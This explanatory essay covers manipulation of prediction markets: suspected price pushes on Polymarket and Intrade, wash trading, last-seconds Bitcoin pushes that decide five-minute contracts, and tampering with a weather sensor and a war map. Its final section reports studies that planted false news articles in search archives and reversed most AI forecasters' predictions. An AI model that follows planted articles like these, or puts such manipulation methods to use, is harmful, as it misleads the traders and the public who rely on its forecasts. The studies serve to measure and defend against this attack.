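In October 2024, a bettor on another Republican, Donald Trump, looked similar to outside observers. Trump's price on Polymarket rose to nearly 67%, and *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025) notes that the rise began as one person was placing large bets through many accounts. He was a French national who bet $45 million, according to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. Prediction markets generally put Trump's chances 5 to 10 points higher than the leading poll-based forecasts did, so it was natural to suspect that someone was pushing up the price.

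Rajiv Sethi, who had studied Trader B, told the Wall Street Journal that manipulation was the likely cause. Crane and Strumpf (2026) report in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* that Sethi withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the trader's identity and motive became known. The trader had paid for private polls and seems to have wanted to make money, according to *When Predictions Become News*. If so, he was the kind of informed trader economists hope a market will attract.

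The evidence that cleared him came from outside the market. Trading records alone can't distinguish someone who buys because he has seen a good poll from someone who buys to raise a campaign's morale. Using many accounts isn't conclusive either, since a manipulator might do it to look like a crowd, and an informed trader might do it to stop others from noticing and copying him. Trader B's standing offers are more suspicious, because he left them in place while results were arriving and people with newer information could trade against him. A bettor who only wanted a good price would have avoided that, though a stubborn one might not have.

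Crane and Strumpf compared the accuracy of markets and polls in 2024 by averaging each forecaster's daily Brier scores. On the national race, four markets without tight betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and three models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. Since the scores all depend on one election result, any forecaster who leaned towards Trump would have done well. The similarity of the four markets' scores is more informative, because it suggests that the high Trump price wasn't unique to Polymarket. It can't rule out that someone pushed the price up, though, because traders elsewhere may have copied Polymarket's price or bet on the difference between exchanges.

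The wash bet, now called wash trading, has also reappeared on Polymarket. People trade with themselves or with partners so that nobody's position really changes. Estimates of how much of this occurs depend heavily on the method.

- *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) counted only accounts that traded with themselves or quickly reversed a trade with the same partner. In the median of 600 markets, this came to 0.97% of trading, which the study calls a lower bound. The highest figure for any market was 22.2%.
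- *Whether Is Not When* (2026) used a method that can follow trades through a network of accounts, and flagged 13.8% of the shares traded in the markets it covered.
- *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) looked for accounts that did most of their trading with a few partners. They made up 17.7% of accounts but only 3.9% of the money spent.

Headline trading volume can also mislead when nobody is manipulating the market. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) removed 50% to 55% of the raw records because they came from the platform's own relay addresses. It also warns that nobody has checked its measure of wash trading against confirmed cases.

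None of these studies shows that fake trades moved Trump's price. Fake trades matter here because people use volume to judge how hard a market is to manipulate. A market with a lot of fake volume is less liquid than it looks, so moving its price costs less than an observer would expect.

### Do manipulators usually lose money?

The recorded cases contain very few actual losses, although they are often taken as proof that manipulators lose. Nobody recorded what the accused bettors in New York or the FDP's supporters in Berlin won or lost. The TradeSports figures are estimates of what a seller could have made or lost, and one of them is a gain. Trader B is the only one who certainly lost money, and it is unclear whether that trader was trying to manipulate the price.

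Failed attempts at manipulation are also more likely to be recorded than successful ones. If a manipulator buys heavily and the price falls straight back, the chart shows an obvious spike, and she has probably lost money because she bought high. If the price stays up, the purchase looks like a response to news, so nobody has a reason to investigate, and she may be able to sell at a profit. Newman's *Manipulation in Political Prediction Markets* takes its examples from Intrade's contracts on John McCain in 2008 and Hillary Clinton in 2007 and from the contracts on Bush in 2004, and a successful attempt that went unnoticed would be very unlikely to appear among them.

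People also infer the motive partly from the loss, so in the recorded cases "manipulator" can come close to meaning "large bettor who turned out to be wrong". Trader B seems to have needed an ulterior motive because he lost $6.9 million on a bet that he could have made more cheaply elsewhere. Had Romney won, Trader B would have made a fortune, and many people would have assumed that he knew something. In the Iowa experiment, Rhode and Strumpf knew which trades were uninformed because they had made them.

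Manipulation can lose money and still succeed. Trader B's entire loss was less than 0.3% of the more than $2.6 billion spent on the 2012 presidential race. Rothschild and Sethi observe that keeping donations flowing to a campaign could be worth several times the cost of moving the price. They found no evidence that this happened, but a rich supporter could reasonably have thought it worth a try.

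The models still give good reason to expect an uninformed price push to lose money on average, but the election cases don't show how often that happens. They also don't cover other kinds of manipulation, such as tampering with the settlement of Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts, which *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* examines.

### Whether accuracy is all that matters

An episode in 2007 led two economists to argue about whether losses and accuracy were the right things to look at. From mid-May, the price of Hillary Clinton becoming president climbed above 40% on Intrade, after months between 20% and 30%. Her chance of winning the Democratic nomination stayed at about 50%. Together, the two prices implied that she had about an 80% chance of becoming president if nominated, which seemed far too high. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz drew attention to the rise. By early July the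 price was back in the mid-20s.

Giberson, in *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market’s Friend*, doubted that anyone could prove manipulation. US commodities law required proof that the accused was able to move the price, meant to do so, and caused an artificial price. Anyone with enough money could move a price on Intrade for a while. But even someone with all the trading records would struggle to show that the price was artificial, because a rich manipulator trades just like a rich person with an unusual opinion. Giberson accepted that the possibility of manipulation taints a price as a forecast, but he sided with Hanson and Oprea in arguing that manipulators help a market in the longer run.

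Zitzewitz replied with a post called "Is Manipulation Good for a Prediction Market? Accuracy Isn't Everything". In *More on Prediction Market Manipulation*, Giberson links to that reply and to his own answer, in which he asked what should be done about manipulation. He also mentions a Massachusetts congressional candidate who openly asked visitors to his website to buy his contracts in a play-money market. The appeal hadn't worked by the time Giberson checked.

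The objection in Zitzewitz's title is a good one, because Hanson and Oprea's result concerns the average error of prices, and manipulation can do harm that doesn't appear in that average. If a false price changes how people vote or donate in the final week of a campaign, more accurate prices in later elections don't undo it. Rothschild and Sethi cite a survey experiment with over 23,000 Dutch voters, in which a party gained support when the researchers presented genuine polls in a way that suggested it had momentum. The level of its support in the polls made no significant difference. A sudden rise in a betting price can suggest momentum too, though the experiment didn't test this.

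Greater accuracy can make the problem worse, because, as Rothschild and Sethi note, a rich partisan gains more by distorting market forecasts when the public trusts them more. Hanson would answer that more manipulation also attracts more traders who bet against it. That is a fair reply about the price, but it doesn't help people who acted on the false price before those traders arrived.

Choo and colleagues found in their laboratory markets that people made worse decisions even when they merely suspected manipulation, and a political opponent could create that suspicion on purpose. The economist Tim Harford, whose column on the Clinton contract Giberson quotes, wondered whether Clinton's own camp had pushed her price up or a rival had done it to make her look like a manipulator. Such a rival wouldn't mind if opposing traders quickly brought the price back down, since a sharp rise and fall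 is what makes people suspect manipulation.

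## Tampering with what a contract settles on

When a manipulator only moves the price, opposing traders can profit because she pays too much for her contracts. If she can also change how the contract pays out, her contracts may be worth more than she paid. Suppose a $1 contract trades at 10 cents because the event has a 10% chance of happening. A manipulator buys 1,000 contracts at an average of 15 cents, then bribes an official, which raises the chance of a payout to 60%. The traders who sold to her expected to make an average of 5 cents per contract, but instead they lose an average of 45 cents.

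Anyone who learns of the bribe should buy too, which moves the price towards 60 cents instead of back to 10. Hanson and Oprea's result that a manipulator can make prices more accurate doesn't apply here, because other traders can no longer expect to profit by betting against her.

Liquidity makes it more expensive to push the price by trading, but it also makes tampering more attractive. In this example, the manipulator expects to make $450 before paying the bribe. If the market were liquid enough for her to buy 10,000 contracts at the same average price, she would expect to make $4,500, and the bribe might cost no more.

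### Traders who can influence the event

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, gave what they believe was the first formal analysis of this problem. They considered companies that let employees bet on whether a project will finish on time. Employees who have bet have a reason to help the project along or hold it up, depending on which side they took.

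Traders' efforts to help and to sabotage the project partly cancel out, and the effort that cancels is wasted. They rarely cancel completely, because in the model each trader's effort depends on the gap between his belief and the market price. Suppose two equally cautious traders put the chance of success at 40% and 10%. The price settles at about 21%, which is 19 points from the optimist's belief but only 11 from the pessimist's, so the optimist makes the greater effort. With two such traders, the net effect is to help a project that looks likely to fail and to sabotage one that looks likely to succeed. The price still reflects everything the traders know, including each other's interference, but the market has changed the event it was supposed to forecast.

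*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two traders, Alice and Bob, who decide the outcome by voting. Each has private information about how to vote, and the contract pays the average of their votes, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Alice trades first, starting from a price of 50 cents, and Bob may trade after her. Under one of the paper's payment rules, the more a trader reduces the squared error of the price, the more that trader earns.

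If Bob is likely to trade and Alice expects his information to favour yes, she moves the price to 75 cents. At that price, Bob earns just as much by raising it to $1 and voting yes as by lowering it to 50 cents and voting no. In equilibrium he votes yes, and Alice gets three quarters of their combined profit. The final price matches the outcome perfectly, but Bob would have voted the same way whatever he knew. Alice moves the price to her honest estimate of the result only if Bob will probably stay out of the market. In one example, the chance that he stays out has to be above 95%.

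### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

Alice and Bob have votes, and the employees work on the project they bet on, but someone who bets on the price of Bitcoin can influence it just by trading Bitcoin. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu study a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. A new contract opens every five minutes, day and night. Until August 2026, each contract settled on the price at a single instant, which an outside service called Chainlink calculated from prices on many exchanges.

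Suppose Bitcoin starts a period at $100,000 and is at $99,980 with ten seconds left. A trader holds 10,000 "up" contracts that cost her 10 cents each. She buys $1.7 million of Bitcoin at an average of $99,995, which pushes the price to $100,010 by the close, and her contracts pay $10,000. If she then sells the Bitcoin at an average of $99,980, she loses about $255 on it, plus trading fees. These numbers are invented, but the push needed in practice is often about this small, since Bitcoin's price changed by less than 0.07% in half of all periods.

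Trading in the contract began on February 12, 2026, which gave Dai and colleagues a natural experiment. They studied trading on Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange, whose price stays very close to Chainlink's. Before any such contracts existed, trading in the last ten seconds of a five-minute period looked like trading in the rest of it. After the launch, the gap between purchases and sales in those ten seconds, relative to the rest of the period, rose by about 50%.

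News probably doesn't explain the heavy trading in the last ten seconds, because it wouldn't keep arriving every five minutes and its effect on the price should last. Bitcoin traders reversed about a tenth of the final price move within the next ten seconds, after the contract had settled. The bursts were also largest when a push to the price could most easily decide the bet. When the contract stood between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, the burst was about 3.9 times as large as in other periods, and about a quarter of the price move reversed.

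Dai and colleagues flagged a period as suspect if net buying or selling in its last ten seconds was at least 16 times the typical amount for ten seconds of that period. This threshold picked out the top tenth of periods, or 1,613 in eight weeks. When the late trading in these periods went against a side that the market had put at 90% to 100%, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. For a forecast of 95%, this higher loss rate would worsen the average Brier score from about 0.01 to 0.31.

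The 34% loss rate covers only half of the suspect periods with such a strong favourite. In the other half, the late trading supported the favourite, which then won 97% of the time. Across both halves, favourites lost about 19% of the time. One would also expect an even split between the two directions if many of the large trades had nothing to do with the bets. A large enough trade will move the price past its starting level whatever the trader's motive, so these upsets don't prove intent by themselves.

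Dai and colleagues rule out hedging as an innocent explanation fairly convincingly. A professional trader who has sold "up" contracts might buy Bitcoin to protect himself against a rise. But in suspect periods with an upward push, the professional market makers together were short only about 1,350 contracts, so they could lose at most about $1,400. Hedging gave them no reason to buy $1.7 million of Bitcoin, the average net purchase in the last ten seconds of those periods.

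### More liquidity and less information

The Bitcoin market became more liquid at the close after the launch. Relative to the rest of the period, the amount that people offered to buy or sell near the current price in the last ten seconds rose by about 5%, and by about another 19% when the bet was near even odds. Dai and colleagues use a model to explain how liquidity can rise while the price becomes less informative.

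In the model, someone first buys a contract that pays if the asset's price rises. The buyer may be an ordinary bettor or a manipulator who knows nothing about the asset's value. Next, a trader who is either informed or trading at random buys or sells the asset. If the contract's buyer is a manipulator, she can place the last order before the contract settles. Otherwise that order comes from another ordinary trader. After each order, dealers set the asset's price at their best estimate of its value.

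If the first order for the asset was a purchase, the manipulator is already winning and does nothing. If it was a sale, she buys. Dealers know that a late purchase may be hers, so they raise the price less in response to one. This makes the asset cheaper to buy, so the market looks more liquid. But the price also rises less when the late buyer has real information.

The manipulator has to limit how often she takes part, because dealers would respond even less if she did so more often. In the paper's numerical example, the formulas imply that she takes part only about 4% of the time. Even so, an ordinary bettor who pays 50 cents for the contract has only a 47% chance of collecting the dollar. After an early fall, a genuine late purchase no longer returns the price fully to its starting level.

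Part of the information loss comes from the model's assumptions. The manipulator replaces a trader who might have been informed. Every order is also the same size, so informed traders can't respond to the extra noise by trading more, as they do in Kyle's model. Dai and colleagues point out that in Kumar and Seppi's (1992) model, the same kind of manipulation leaves prices just as informative. The price reversals on Binance are better evidence, since they show that some of the last price move before settlement was noise.

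### Who made the money

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profit of each wallet, or account. They labelled a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five suspect periods and made a total of at least $2,000 in them. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. Together, these wallets gained $8.2 million in the suspect periods, while professional market makers lost $0.6 million and everyone else lost $7.6 million.

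The 821 wallets had to show a gain, because Dai and colleagues selected them for their profits. With so many wallets, some would have made $2,000 in the suspect periods by luck. The 821 roughly broke even in normal periods, which Dai and colleagues take as a sign that the wallets profited from manipulation, but lucky bettors would also tend to break even in those periods. Other profit thresholds give totals between $4.1 million and $10 million, but they also select wallets by profit. A stronger test would select wallets by their profits in half of the suspect periods and measure their profits in the other half.

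The Binance data also don't identify who traded, so they can't directly link these wallets to the pushes. Some of the owners may have bet on the right side without moving Bitcoin's price. The $8.2 million is therefore best read as an estimate of how much money went to consistent winners in the suspect periods, not as the proven takings of 821 manipulators.

### Settling on an average

The first version of the study appeared on June 30, 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. On July 30, Polymarket announced that it would settle these contracts on an average price. From August 14, the five-minute contract used the average over 60 seconds, so pushing the price during the last ten seconds would move the settlement price only a sixth as much as before.

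Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the 60-second rule.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extra net trading on Binance in the last ten seconds, compared with 2025 | 30% | 13% |
| Periods with a burst large enough to count as suspect | 10.3% | 6.2% |
| Losses by favourites at 90% or more, when late trading went against them | 27% | 2.5% |
| Losses by such favourites in normal periods | 0.7% | 2.0% |
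| Profit in suspect periods of 921 wallets selected before the change | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

Under the new rule, most of the average is already fixed ten seconds before the close, so the researchers measured the favourite's odds 60 seconds before the close instead. The remaining bursts were no longer larger when the bet was near even odds, and the price reversal disappeared.

The collapse in profits is not conclusive evidence of manipulation, because only 323 of the 921 wallets were still trading, and wallets that had won by luck would have stopped winning whether or not the rule had changed. A rough check suggests that luck explains only part of the $7.4 million. Dai and colleagues applied their selection rule to the period after the change, using trading over the whole last minute to define suspect periods, and found 184 wallets with $1.1 million in profits. They saw little sign of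 manipulation in that period, so the selection rule can evidently find profits of about that size without manipulation.

The second row of the table also suggests that the original method flagged many periods with no manipulation. If manipulation had almost stopped, most of the 6.2% were ordinary large trades, and there were probably about as many of those before the change.

Manipulators could have tried spreading their trades over the full minute. Some trading did move earlier, but it wasn't concentrated in the periods where it could decide the bet. But strong favourites lost more often when net trading over the whole minute went heavily against them (8.8%, compared with 1.8% in normal periods), though real news could cause both the trading and the losses. Averaging makes pushing the price more expensive but still possible, so a market with much larger bets might need a longer average.

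A longer contract also seems to help. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract settled the same way as the five-minute one before August, but the extra trading at its close was only about 7%, with no sign of a price reversal. Over fifteen minutes, Bitcoin usually moves further from its starting price, so a small push at the end is less likely to change the result.

### A weather sensor and a war map

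Other contracts settle on a measurement or report that someone may be able to falsify directly. DL News reported that on the evenings of April 6 and 15, 2026, the temperature recorded at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris rose sharply and then quickly fell. Polymarket had contracts on the temperature in Paris, and betting on each of those days was more than double the usual amount for April, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* reports that the winnings were $34,000, including $21,000 for one trader, and that the estimated chance of the temperature passing 18°C was about 1%. At 1 cent per contract, winning $21,000 takes about $210 in bets.

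Météo-France, the national weather agency, inspected the station and filed a police complaint about tampering, citing physical findings on one of the instruments. Newswav notes that the hairdryer story is unverified, despite Travel Extra's headline. The complaint is good evidence that somebody interfered with the sensor, but it doesn't show who did it or whether they had placed the bets. Anyone who bet against a warm evening lost, though they were probably right about the weather.

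Five months earlier, a false entry on a map had apparently settled a bet on the war in Ukraine. The Polymarket contract paid out if Russia captured Myrnohrad by mid-November 2025, and it relied on a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the map showed a Russian advance that hadn't happened, which vanished after the bet was resolved. Responsible Statecraft adds that Polymarket had paid the winners before the edit disappeared.

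The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that someone made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit", but doesn't mention betting. It dates the edit to the night of November 15 to 16 in US Eastern time, whereas 404 Media reports that the map changed before 10:48 UTC on November 15, many hours earlier. The exact timing of the false edit and the motive for it are therefore not well established.

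The institute now adds a note to the map while staff are editing it and another when the day's changes are final. A contract that settled only on the final version would be harder to manipulate with a brief false entry, just as a 60-second average is harder to move than a single price.

### How this differs from planted evidence

Like a planted article, the false map entry corrupted a source that other people rely on, and it could have misled someone using the map to forecast the war.

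But a planted article doesn't change the event or the official record of it, so traders who recognize the deception can still profit. When the map decides the payout, traders who bet against a false entry lose unless someone corrects the map in time.

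## Tests that plant false news for AI forecasters

Unlike a trader, an AI forecaster earns nothing by recognizing a false news story, and nobody else can profit by correcting its forecast. Two studies from late 2026 measured how planted false articles affect AI forecasts. In both, a single article changed most of the forecasts that contradicted it, provided the forecaster found the article.

Small trials in 2025 had already suggested the same. Lu and Zhang note that researchers gave research agents (AI systems that search the web and write up what they find) a link to fake news in five scenarios, including a question about which team would win the 2026 NBA championship. Three of the four commercial agents followed the fake site every time, while Google's ignored it. But the link was part of the user's question, so the trials didn't show whether an agent would find such a site by itself. The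 researchers could also revise a site that had failed to mislead an agent, which made the site more likely to succeed.

### Small models searching a large archive

Lu and Zhang tested three AI forecasters on 500 yes/no questions from ForecastBench whose answers were already known, two thirds of them from Polymarket. The forecasters looked for evidence in an archive of 17.4 million real news articles from about 10,600 publishers. They could see only articles that a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast, which kept them from reading about the outcome. The researchers used the collection date because the dates printed on articles can be wrong. They added false articles to their own copy of the archive and published nothing on the web.

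All three forecasters used small open models. Two used Qwen with different settings. The standard version read up to ten articles per question. The cautious version was told to remember that most events of this kind don't happen, and it read only articles it rated highly relevant, five at most. The third forecaster used Hermes, a model from another family.

One false article per question, arguing for "yes", reversed 56% of the standard version's "no" forecasts. On average, it raised the forecast probability by 13 percentage points. Three articles reversed 70%, five reversed 74% and ten reversed 89%, so one article was enough for most of these reversals. When the researchers ran the standard version twice without false articles, 12% of its forecasts switched between "yes" and "no" by chance.

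The forecasters' searches returned 84% of the false articles. The model rated the false articles 5.8 out of 6 for relevance on average, compared with 3.4 for the genuine ones. This is unsurprising because journalists rarely write about the exact event in a forecasting question. When a search returned none of the false articles, the forecast hardly changed.

Lu and Zhang then used five articles per question and varied what the articles argued for. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

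| Articles in the archive | Standard version | Cautious version | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine news only | 0.250 | 0.184 | 0.226 |
| Plus five neutral articles | 0.272 | 0.227 | 0.252 |
| Plus five against the original forecast | 0.346 | 0.372 | – |
| Plus five arguing for "yes" | 0.451 | 0.432 | 0.367 |
| Plus five arguing for "no" | 0.217 | 0.177 | – |

The third row is the closest to what a manipulator would do, because manipulators have a reason to act mainly when a forecast goes against them. The cautious version was the better of the two Qwen forecasters, but it switched sides on 73% of the questions, and its score worsened from 0.184 to 0.372. Answering 50% to every question would have scored much better.

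Most of this damage seems to have come from the slant of the articles, but some came simply from adding articles. The neutral articles in the second row were also made up, but they were supposed to give equal weight to both answers. They still raised the cautious version's score to 0.227, nearly a quarter of the way to 0.372, and reversed about 23% of its forecasts.

The control may even understate the effect of the slant, because some of the "neutral" articles weren't neutral. One question was whether Tether, a cryptocurrency company, would become insolvent in 2025. The neutral article for it opens with subpoenas and a shortfall of nearly $1 billion in the company's reserves, so a reader probably wouldn't think both answers were equally likely.

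In some cases the forecast ended up far from the market price. The standard version gave a 15% chance that China would lift its ban on Bitcoin by the end of June, when the market price was 1%. After reading false reports of a draft government directive, the forecaster answered 85%. If a trader had moved a market price that far, anyone who knew better could have made a large profit by betting against it.

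A third study found a similar effect in a small model trained specially for forecasting. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, gave the model one misleading article on each of 489 questions. On 81% of the questions, the model's forecast moved towards the article and its written reasoning cited it. On 15%, the model mentioned the article but did not follow it, and on 2.5% its forecast moved without any mention of the article. These figures don't count reversals, so they aren't comparable with the 56% above.

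A reader of the model's reasoning can therefore usually see which article changed the forecast, but would still have to check whether the story was true. The reasoning showed the influence of genuine news less reliably. When Sarfati and colleagues removed a real article and the forecast moved by more than 5 points, the written reasoning showed no detectable change in 23% of cases.

These results might not apply to better forecasters. Lu and Zhang's models forecast poorly even before any manipulation. Only 15% of the questions resolved "yes", so answering 15% to every question would have scored 0.127. The market prices scored 0.074.

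### Stronger models

Zhang and Stadie tested five much stronger models from five companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20. They asked 183 questions about share prices, such as how much a company's shares would gain or lose over the next five days. Another 308 were yes/no questions about sports, politics and economic releases, taken from ForecastBench, Polymarket and Kalshi (another prediction market). All the questions dated from 2026, and they checked that the models didn't already know what had happened in that period.

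Each false article reported an invented event and left the model to draw its own conclusion, without giving it any instructions. The researchers tested separately whether a forecaster would find the article and what it would do after reading it, whereas Lu and Zhang's 56% combines the two.

To test how reading a false article affects forecasts, the researchers put it at the top of the five passages that the model used as evidence. The reversal rate was 82% on the stock questions and 74% on the prediction-market questions. Forecasts that already agreed with the article stayed on its side 90% of the time on the stock questions and 95% on the prediction-market questions. On the stock questions, the reversal rate ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97% for Grok 4.20. On the prediction-market questions, the four models tested all had rates between 73% and 77%.

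The 82% for stocks is probably an overestimate. Many of the original forecasts were close to zero, so a slight change could turn a predicted gain of 0.1% into a predicted loss. This helps explain why 17% of the forecasts reversed when the researchers simply ran the forecaster again. The researchers also kept only stock articles that had already moved a different model in the intended direction. But neither point explains most of the effect. Among stock forecasts that opposed the article and were large enough for someone to act on, one article still reversed 76%.

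The 74% for prediction-market questions is more reliable because the researchers didn't select those articles by whether they changed another model's forecasts. Forecasts also rarely changed sides by chance. When the false article was in the archive but the forecaster hadn't found it, only 5% of the forecasts that opposed it reversed.

As a control, Zhang and Stadie put a genuine article in the same top position. It came from the same weeks, and the forecaster hadn't found it in its own search. Since a genuine article isn't planted to push the forecast in a particular direction, they counted how often the decision changed in any direction. A decision changed if the forecast crossed 50% on a yes/no question, or if it switched between "up", "down" and a move too small to act on for a stock.

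| Article in the top position | Stock decisions changed | Prediction-market decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| False article | 64% | 52% |
| Genuine article | 22% | 17% |

The false articles also moved stock forecasts more than the genuine ones did, by a median of 1 percentage point compared with 0.2. So having something new to read doesn't fully explain the effect.

This doesn't mean the models trusted false news more than true news. The researchers hadn't chosen the genuine articles for their importance to the question, while each false article reported an event that would have mattered a great deal if it had happened. For example, xAI's system first predicted a 1.4% gain in Disney's shares over five days. After finding a false report of a $2.5 billion fine, it predicted a 2.4% loss, which would have been a sensible response to a real fine.

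The explanations given with the forecasts suggest that the models rarely considered whether the event was real. Zhang and Stadie had another model read the explanation for each forecast. Among the explanations from forecasters that searched once, 95% gave the invented event as a reason for the forecast, and only 6% expressed any doubt that it had happened.

### How often the forecasters found the article

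A planted article has no effect if the forecaster never reads it, so in the next test Zhang and Stadie added the false article to an archive of genuine news and let each system search as it normally would. They compared a forecaster that searches once with two systems they had rebuilt: the AIA Forecaster, which has ten agents and a supervisor, and xAI's system, which averages eight forecasts.

Each table cell gives the share of runs in which the system found the article, then the reversal rate across all runs, including those in which it didn't find the article.

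| Questions | One search | AIA Forecaster | xAI's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17%, 33% | 88%, 33% | 90%, 41% |
| Sports | 23%, 16% | 88%, 22% | 85%, 26% |
| Politics | 33%, 31% | 98%, 63% | 97%, 74% |
| Economic releases | 28%, 30% | 89%, 46% | 83%, 57% |

The two larger systems found the article about nine times in ten because they search so much more. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report that Stadie co-wrote, describes effective search as arguably the most critical part of forecasting. Each agent chooses its own searches, basing each new one on what it has already found. Ten agents searching this way will find obscure articles that a single search would miss, whether useful or planted.

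On stocks, the AIA Forecaster and the single search both had a reversal rate of 33%, but mostly for different reasons. The single search rarely found the article, and about 20% of its opposing forecasts reversed even when it hadn't, so most of its reversals were due to chance. The AIA Forecaster nearly always found the article, so Zhang and Stadie attribute most of its reversals to the article.

When the AIA Forecaster found the article, its forecasts changed less than those of forecasters that searched once. The 88% counts every run in which at least one of the ten agents found the article, and the others may not have. Each agent also read about 22 passages, compared with five for a single search, so one false article was a smaller part of its evidence. When the researchers put the article at the top of every agent's first search results, the system reversed 54% of the stock forecasts that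 had opposed the article, compared with 80% for forecasters that searched once.

The results for politics are the most worrying because many manipulators would have a motive there. The two larger systems reversed 63% and 74% of the forecasts that contradicted the article, without anyone forcing it on them.

Plenty of genuine news on the same point can keep a false article out of the passages a forecaster reads. Some of the prediction-market questions asked whether a price would be above a certain level on a certain date. On these questions, the single search found the false article in only 5% of runs, because so many genuine price reports ranked above it. When the false article was among the five passages, it reversed 88% of the opposing forecasts.

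The systems may not find the article as often on the open web. Zhang and Stadie's archives held only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages each, and their copies of the two systems could search nothing else. A real manipulator's article would compete with far more material, and a search engine might rank it low or leave it out. But Lu and Zhang's forecasters found most of the false articles in a much larger archive, although they too searched only a limited period. Neither team tested on the live web, which would have meant publishing false news.

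### Sports questions and longer horizons

Sports forecasts were the hardest to change. When the article was among the five passages, the single-search forecaster reversed 51% of opposing forecasts on sports, compared with 88% on politics and 83% on economic releases. The AIA Forecaster reversed only 31% on sports, even with the article at the top of its search results. This may be because both teams' past results are good evidence about a match, so one piece of news should matter less. A political question may depend on a single decision, so a false report about that decision can seem to settle it.

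Planted articles also had less effect on longer-range forecasts. Zhang and Stadie repeated the stock test with ForecastBench's own questions about 37 companies, asking for forecasts 7 and 30 days ahead on each question, with the false article among the evidence.

| System | Reversal rate at 7 days | Reversal rate at 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One search, three models | 72% | 54% |
| AIA Forecaster | 53% | 38% |
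| xAI's system | 95% | 39% |

These estimates are rough because they are based on only 37 companies. The 95% confidence interval for xAI's system at 30 days runs from 17% to 61%. The direction of the change makes sense, since a share price has more time to recover from one bad day and other news will arrive in the meantime. Lu and Zhang similarly found that five articles arguing for "yes" reversed 74% of the standard version's opposing forecasts on Polymarket questions but 58% on Metaculus questions, which look further ahead and have more detailed rules.

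This wouldn't deter a manipulator who only needs the forecast to be wrong for a few days. She could also wait, because a long-range forecast becomes a short-range one as the date approaches.

### Why average accuracy barely moved

On the 183 stock questions, the forecasters that searched once got the direction right about as often with a false article as without one, even though many forecasts reversed. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 12.

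Zhang and Stadie set the direction of each article without knowing how the share price would move. That direction was right on 96 questions and wrong on 87.

| Direction of the planted article | Questions | Right direction without the article | Right direction with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 96 | 45.6% | 86.0% |
| Wrong | 87 | 50.4% | 14.9% |
| All | 183 | 47.9% | 52.2% |

The figure of 52.2% is the average of the two groups, weighted by the number of questions in each:

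(96 × 86.0 + 87 × 14.9) / 183 = 52.2

Large gains on about half the questions offset large losses on the rest. Something similar probably helped the observers in Oprea and colleagues' laboratory markets, where the manipulators' target was the true value in half of the rounds. The same pattern appeared in the repeat with ForecastBench's questions, where overall accuracy rose from 55% to 56% but was 27% when the article pointed to the wrong outcome and 88% when it pointed to the right one.

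A real manipulator may be wrong much more often than a coin flip. A company that plants good news because it knows that bad news is coming will usually be pointing the wrong way. Suppose a manipulator's direction is right only 20% of the time, and that forecasters follow her articles as readily as they did in the test. Their accuracy would then be

0.2 × 86.0 + 0.8 × 14.9 = 29.1

or about 29%. Without her articles, the same mix of questions would give 49%, so she would have cost the forecasters 20 points. By the same arithmetic, accuracy would stay level if she were right about 47% of the time. If she were right 80% of the time, it would rise from about 47% to 72%, even though every story she planted was false.

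Zhang and Stadie's prediction-market questions come closer to the harmful case, because the planted articles usually argue against the market price. If a market puts an event at 80% and such prices are accurate, an article arguing that the event won't happen supports the wrong outcome four times out of five. The planted news in the stock questions wasn't tilted toward the wrong outcome in this way, so the steady average on those questions is a poor guide to results on the prediction-market questions.

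The forecasters also had very little accuracy to lose. Share prices over a few days are hard to predict, and 47.9% is about what coin flips would get. An article that changes one chance-level guess to another doesn't change the average accuracy.

A good forecaster has more at stake. Suppose one gets the direction right on 80% of its questions, and someone plants articles that point the right way half the time. In Zhang and Stadie's prediction-market test, 74% of opposing forecasts switched to the article's side and 95% of agreeing forecasts stayed there. At those rates, out of 200 questions:

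- On the 100 questions where the article is right, 80 forecasts already agree with it and 76 of them stay. Another 15 of the 20 that oppose it switch, so 91 end up right.
- On the 100 questions where the article is wrong, 80 forecasts correctly oppose it, but only 21 of them hold out. One of the 20 that wrongly agree with it changes sides, so 22 end up right.

That makes 113 right out of 200, so accuracy falls from 80% to about 56%. The real fall might be smaller if a forecaster with good evidence is harder to mislead. But the best systems are accurate enough that false news could make them much worse. *AIA Forecaster* reports a Brier score of 0.108 on 498 ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters.

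Scoring forecasts only on direction also misses some of the harm. In the stock test, the false articles made the forecasters predict larger moves. Their average error in predicting the size of a return grew by 0.27 percentage points, even though they got the direction right slightly more often.

The Brier score would show the same problem in yes/no forecasts. Suppose a forecaster answers 49% or 51% and is on the right side half the time, which gives a score of about 0.25. If planted articles push its answers to 20% or 80%, and it is still on the right side half the time, the score worsens to 0.34. A person who relies on these forecasts now has reason to make much bigger bets on them.

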